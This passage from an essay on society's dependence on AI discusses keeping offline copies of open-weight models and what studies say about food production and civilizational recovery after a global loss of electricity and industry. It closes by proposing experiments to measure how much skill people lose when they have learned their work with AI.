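Few people seem to have made such copies. Starry Hope reports that Project NOMAD had more than 43,000 stars on GitHub, a website for sharing software, by mid-November 2026. A star is only a bookmark, but even if each one represented a working machine, there would be one machine for every 190,000 people in the world.

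Owners also need to check that a copy works, which they can do by disconnecting the computer from the internet, restarting it and using it for a day. This should reveal any program that still needs an online login. A USB stick can lose data if left unused for years, so owners should keep copies on more than one device and test them regularly. Memory prices have made this preparation harder. Project NOMAD put a 32 GB set of a common type of memory at $360–440 in early 2026, more than the price of a complete refurbished PC.

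Open-weight copies have a great advantage over hosted models because nobody can withdraw them. They would have kept working under an order like the one against Claude Fable 5. AISI points out that this also makes them risky. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't recall the copies, and users can remove its safeguards. A country that wants open-weight models as a fallback has to accept some of that risk, or choose models that are useful in an emergency but not the most capable at cyberattacks.

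An offline copy also protects less well against silent errors than against outages, because it may share the mistakes of the model it replaces. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Qwen3.8-27B as distilled from the larger model, meaning its developers trained it partly to imitate that model. It could well have inherited some of its errors.

Even an unusual choice of training data doesn't guarantee that a model is independent of others. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model Willison describes, on English text from before 1931. To make it a usable chatbot, they used one Claude model to judge its answers and trained it on conversations with another. They admit that this influenced its behaviour. A manual written before any of these models existed can't have picked up their mistakes, so it's worth keeping one on the same disk as an offline model.

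## If power and industry failed too: studies of food and recovery

An offline model needs electricity, and so does the industry behind modern farming. Losing AI would not in itself take away either, because the power stations, fertiliser plants and fields would still be there. But if the failure spread to the power supply and lasted for months, food would become the most urgent problem. Several studies suggest that the world could feed itself without electricity and industry if many people quickly learned to farm by hand.

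### Three ways the failure could spread

The failure could spread fastest through control rooms. If an AI system that balanced supply and demand on the grid stopped, operators might have only seconds to take over, as little time as the Iberian operators had. But a blackout leaves most equipment intact, and Spain and Portugal had power again within a day. A blackout would cause widespread hunger only if operators still could not complete a black start after weeks of trying.

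Software would fail more slowly. A program that an AI model wrote keeps running after the model is gone, until a security certificate expires, a supplier changes a file format or an attacker finds a flaw. Suppose a power company has 500 such programs and each needs an urgent repair once every five years, which makes 100 repairs a year. If its programmers can manage only 60 a year without AI, another 40 programs stop working each year. The company would probably have time to train more programmers or go back to simpler software, unless one of the first failures was in something essential.

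The third possibility is that one event disables both AI and the power supply. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) lists four events that might cut off electricity worldwide: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks and a very deadly pandemic. A solar storm can destroy large transformers, which are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to produce. A high-altitude nuclear explosion can also damage electronics, so it might destroy laptops kept for running offline models.

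The pandemic is the closest of the four to a loss of AI. Frightened workers stay at home, maintenance stops, and the grid fails although nothing has damaged it. Luisa Rodriguez (2020) reports in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* one expert's claim that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40% or more of people die or stop working. She couldn't find a written source for this, and nobody knows whether losing machines that did 40% of the work would have the same effect.

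A common cause seems the most likely way to lose both AI and electricity for years, because the other two leave the equipment standing. In *Systemic Existential Risk*, Manheim proposes that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this may be inevitable as technology develops. If so, looking only at individual causes would miss some of the danger. But this is a hypothesis, and he doesn't show how likely a collapse from such fragility is.

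### Harvests without fertiliser, fuel or pumps

Moersdorf and her co-authors estimated how much corn, rice, soybean and wheat the world could grow after a global loss of electricity. These four crops supply 57% of the calories in the human diet. The researchers divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres across and looked at how yields around 2010 varied with four inputs: nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They also allowed for temperature, moisture and soil. For each crop, they fitted a formula of the form

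ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each *x* is an input or a local condition and each β is the strength of its effect. Because the effects add up on a logarithmic scale, they multiply on the yield itself. For wheat, going from the heaviest use of nitrogen to the lightest cuts the yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39%. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34%, of its yield. Most fields would lose less because they use far less than the maximum today.

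The researchers then removed the inputs in two phases. In the first year, powered irrigation stops, but tractors keep running because stored diesel would last agriculture about a year. Farmers have about 12% of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, left over from earlier production. The researchers had no figures for leftover pesticides, so they assumed a similar share. People slaughter most livestock for food, which also reduces the supply of manure.

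From the second year, farmers have no fuel, fertiliser or pesticides. They keep one head of cattle for every five hectares to pull ploughs, and each animal's manure supplies about 40 kg of nitrogen a year. That is 8 kg per hectare, whereas an intensive wheat farm today typically uses well over 100 kg.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
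| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |

Regions with industrial farming lose the most. From the second year, the average fall is almost 48% in North America and Oceania and about 44% in Europe and South America, and it could reach 75% in parts of Central Europe. Africa loses less, about 26% over both phases, because many of its farmers already use few of these inputs. Countries that import food would also suffer from other countries' poor harvests. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* finds that most would lose 25–50% of their food imports.

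The model compares places that use many inputs with similar places that use few. Its most important assumption, implicit in this comparison, is that a farm that suddenly loses its inputs will perform like one that never had them. But farmers who have never had tractors own hand tools and working animals, plant varieties that suit their conditions, and know how to farm that way. A farmer in Iowa would have none of this in the first spring. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave out farmers' knowledge, crop varieties and seed supply because no suitable global data existed. Most corn farmers, for example, plant hybrid seed bought from large companies, and seed saved from those plants may do badly.

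Two other weaknesses make the results too optimistic. The model overestimates yields on the poorest land, so it may understate losses in Africa. It also implies that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which the researchers attribute to possible problems in the data. This might partly explain why rice yields fall so little further in the second phase. The model leaves out crop rotation and other sources of fertiliser, which could help farmers, but the researchers think most of the missing factors would make the losses worse.

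### Could everyone still eat?

Halving the harvest would not necessarily starve half the world, because people now feed a lot of edible food to animals, turn some into fuel and waste some. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, a 2016 conference paper by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, calculated whether ending most of this would leave enough food for everyone. They assumed that yields would fall by 60%, to roughly pre-industrial levels. They based this on old records, such as American wheat yields in 1860, which were about 70% below the world average in 2000.

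In their plan, people stop giving edible crops to livestock and halve the 35% of food that is lost after harvest. Farmers plant beans and other legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil, and fertilise their fields with composted human waste and the ash of old wood from landfills. Cole and colleagues conclude that the world could then produce 115% of the food it needs. But the food would not be where the people are:

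| Continent | Food per person per day (kcal) | Months of stored food | People to move (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 1,300 | 6.9 | 280 out |
| Africa | 1,800 | 1.7 | 160 out |
| Asia | 2,200 | 3.4 | None |
| South America | 3,300 | 5.0 | None |
| North America | 5,500 | 9.7 | 400 in |
| Oceania | 7,400 | 13.2 | 40 in |

Moving 440 million people in one year would mean about 1.2 million departures every day, on ships driven by wind. Cole and colleagues propose sending the ships back full of grain, so that people still waiting could hold out longer. They say that they consider only what is technically possible and leave economics and politics for later. This is a large omission, since North American governments would have to admit 400 million people during a famine. They add that moving people between continents would probably be unnecessary if people also fished from sailing ships,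 extracted food from crop residues and planted more land.

The 15% margin is also thin, and would disappear if yields fell by 65% instead of 60%. Population growth of about a tenth since 2016 would use up most of it too, because a field farmed by preindustrial methods would produce no more now than it did then. But if yields fell by only 48%, the worst average in the crop model, the same calculation would give about 150% of what people needed in 2016. The calculation makes it plausible that the world could grow enough food, but it doesn't show that the food would reach people.

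Timing may be the hardest part. Cole and colleagues estimate that the world has about four months of stored food. They accept that most people who would have to farm by hand don't know how and aren't used to physical work, and that making tools would take time. They expect these problems to be short-lived and stored food to feed people in the meantime, but a grain crop usually takes at least three months to grow, and many farmers would have to wait for the right season to plant. The year of stored diesel in the crop model would help a great deal, because farmers could keep using tractors while they trained animals and made ploughs. They couldn't do this in Cole's worst case, in which all unshielded electronics are destroyed.

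Cole and colleagues recommend cheap preparations. They want governments to distribute instructions for farming without industry in advance, since a disaster might stop nearly all electronic communication, and to add the subject to existing emergency training. They also want more experiments. Storing several years of food would be far more expensive and would raise prices for people who are already hungry. Cole and colleagues say that protecting transformers against solar storms is fairly straightforward, but that protecting all electronics against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would cost much more.

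Related studies reach similarly hopeful conclusions. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, find that nearly everyone could have water, shelter, basic medicine and transport in the short and medium term. Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled*, consider an even worse disaster and conclude that minimal preparation could make it possible to feed everyone. But David Denkenberger co-authored all three papers and the crop model, so their findings are not independent. Nobody has tested the whole plan, even in one district.

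### Would people survive a collapse?

If the plan failed, billions could die. Few people have studied whether the survivors could ever rebuild. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* says that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else. She acknowledges that her work is preliminary. One section took her five to ten hours and relied on popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

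Rodriguez defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, industrial farming and government, for more than six months. The mildest of her three cases begins with the death of half the world's population but no damage to infrastructure. She doubts that this would cause a worldwide collapse. If it did, she expects stored goods to last the survivors between one and ten years, and tens of millions of people to go on living by farming, hunting and gathering. Cole's estimate of four months is for feeding everyone, and stored food lasts for years in Rodriguez's case only because so many people have died.

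Her argument against extinction is partly arithmetical. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it rises to 45%, but she finds it implausible that groups so large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

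The assumption of independence also makes three machines look safer than they are. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would raise the risk, but replies that groups in different regions would face different droughts, diseases and conflicts. Her reply is reasonable for weather but less reasonable for missing skills, because if people everywhere had relied on the same kind of machine for the same skills, they would all lack those skills at once.

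Rodriguez uses the Franklin expedition to show how deadly a lack of skill can be. More than 100 fit, well-equipped men died after becoming stranded in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for thousands of years. But in a worldwide collapse, many survivors would, like the Inuit, already know how to feed themselves where they live. She estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow most of what they eat, and thinks at least a tenth of them would keep the land and supplies they need. This is a better argument against extinction than the arithmetic, because these farmers depend little on the systems that would fail.

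### Coal, books and Roman concrete

Survival would not guarantee recovery, but the philosopher Toby Ord argues for optimism in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. He points out that civilisation arose independently in several parts of the world, and that survivors would have advantages its founders lacked. They would have domesticated plants and animals, metal they could take from ruins instead of smelting from ore, and, in many places, tools and written knowledge.

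Will MacAskill, another philosopher, is more worried about coal. According to a summary of his book *What We Owe the Future* on the video channel A Happier World, survivors would probably need fossil fuels to industrialise again, and people are rapidly using up the coal that is easy to reach. Ord thinks abandoned mines would make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century.

Rodriguez notes in a draft on recovery that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice as much as the whole of Britain in 1850. A shortage of easily reached coal is therefore not yet a convincing reason to expect permanent collapse, though it could become one if people keep burning coal. Survivors could also use charcoal or repair some existing dams. Rodriguez points out that a second or third collapse would be harder to recover from, because each recovery would use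 up more of what was left.

The dispute over knowledge matters more for a society that depends on AI. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. She admits that people have lost skills even with examples in front of them. People on the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete although the Pantheon still stood in Rome. She argues that modern people are safer from such losses because they have books.

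But the Roman architect Vitruvius also wrote down how to make concrete with volcanic ash, and copies of his treatise survived the Middle Ages. The engineers who remade Fogbank had written records too, and still needed about two years. Books seem to preserve simple and useful knowledge well, such as how diseases spread or why farmers rotate crops. They preserve advanced manufacturing much less well, so survivors might recover the technology of 1900 long before they could make a modern chip.

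In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez estimated that rebuilding from a world of hunter-gatherers would take 100 to 3,700 years, or up to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She put the chance of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%, counting only the risk that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity first. This range leaves out war and the possibility that people survive but never industrialise. She published the draft more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably wrong. By then she thought permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because of extreme climate change.

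Historical cases support both sides. A Happier World notes that Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, while Rome needed 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak. Hiroshima could draw on working railways and factories in the rest of Japan, whereas the empire that had supplied Rome was gone. A global loss of industry would also leave survivors without outside support, as in Rome, although people today would know far more.

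Conflict could delay recovery even if resources and knowledge survived. Moersdorf and her co-authors warn that governments might ban food exports out of fear while there was still enough to share. Haydn Belfield discusses the longer term in a chapter of *How worlds collapse* (Centeno, 2023). Summarising his view in a comment on the video, he said that neither extinction nor permanent collapse is likely after a catastrophe, though he can't rule them out. He is more concerned with which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. A society could regain its technology under a dictatorship that had won control of the food, and judged only by industrial output, that recovery would look like a success.

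### People who learned their work with AI

None of these studies models a population that learned its work with AI. Most are from 2023 or earlier, when few people had. Studies of food disasters also tend to remove one thing at a time. For example, *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) models a world that loses its crops but keeps its infrastructure, the opposite of the case in Moersdorf. Isolating one loss makes the calculations possible, but it leaves out how losses of industry and skill might combine.

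AI might make little difference to people's ability to grow food by hand. Most people in rich countries couldn't plough with oxen even before chatbots existed. Subsistence farmers could teach them, but they live mainly in Africa and Asia, while the heaviest losses would be in North America, Oceania and Europe. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that small farms still using traditional methods could help to retrain others, but the regions with the heaviest losses have relatively few such farms.

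AI is more likely to affect how long the power stays off. Cole and colleagues cautiously assumed that industry would be gone indefinitely, so their food estimate doesn't depend on quick repairs. But in the crop model, yields depend heavily on the length of the outage. If engineers restored enough power within a year, farmers would face only the first phase, in which soybean yields fall by 15%. If repairs took another year because too few engineers could work without AI, farmers would run out of diesel and fertiliser, and yields would fall by 42%. A delay of a few months could have a similar effect if it made farmers miss a planting season.

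Dependence on AI could also undermine Rodriguez's argument that recovery would be quick. She thinks recovery becomes much harder once it takes longer than a human lifetime, because the people who ran the old systems will have died. If AI had been running those systems for 40 years, most of these people might have retired or died before the collapse began. The survivors would still have the machines and the books, but hardly any of them would have used either without AI.

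Researchers could begin to measure this by asking teams of grid engineers and transformer makers to plan a restoration, some with AI and some without. They could then compare how long each plan would take and how many mistakes it contained. The extra delay without AI could replace the fixed one-year first phase in the crop model. A small farming trial would help with the other large gap by giving modern farmers oxen and hand tools for a season and comparing their harvest with that of people who have always farmed that way.
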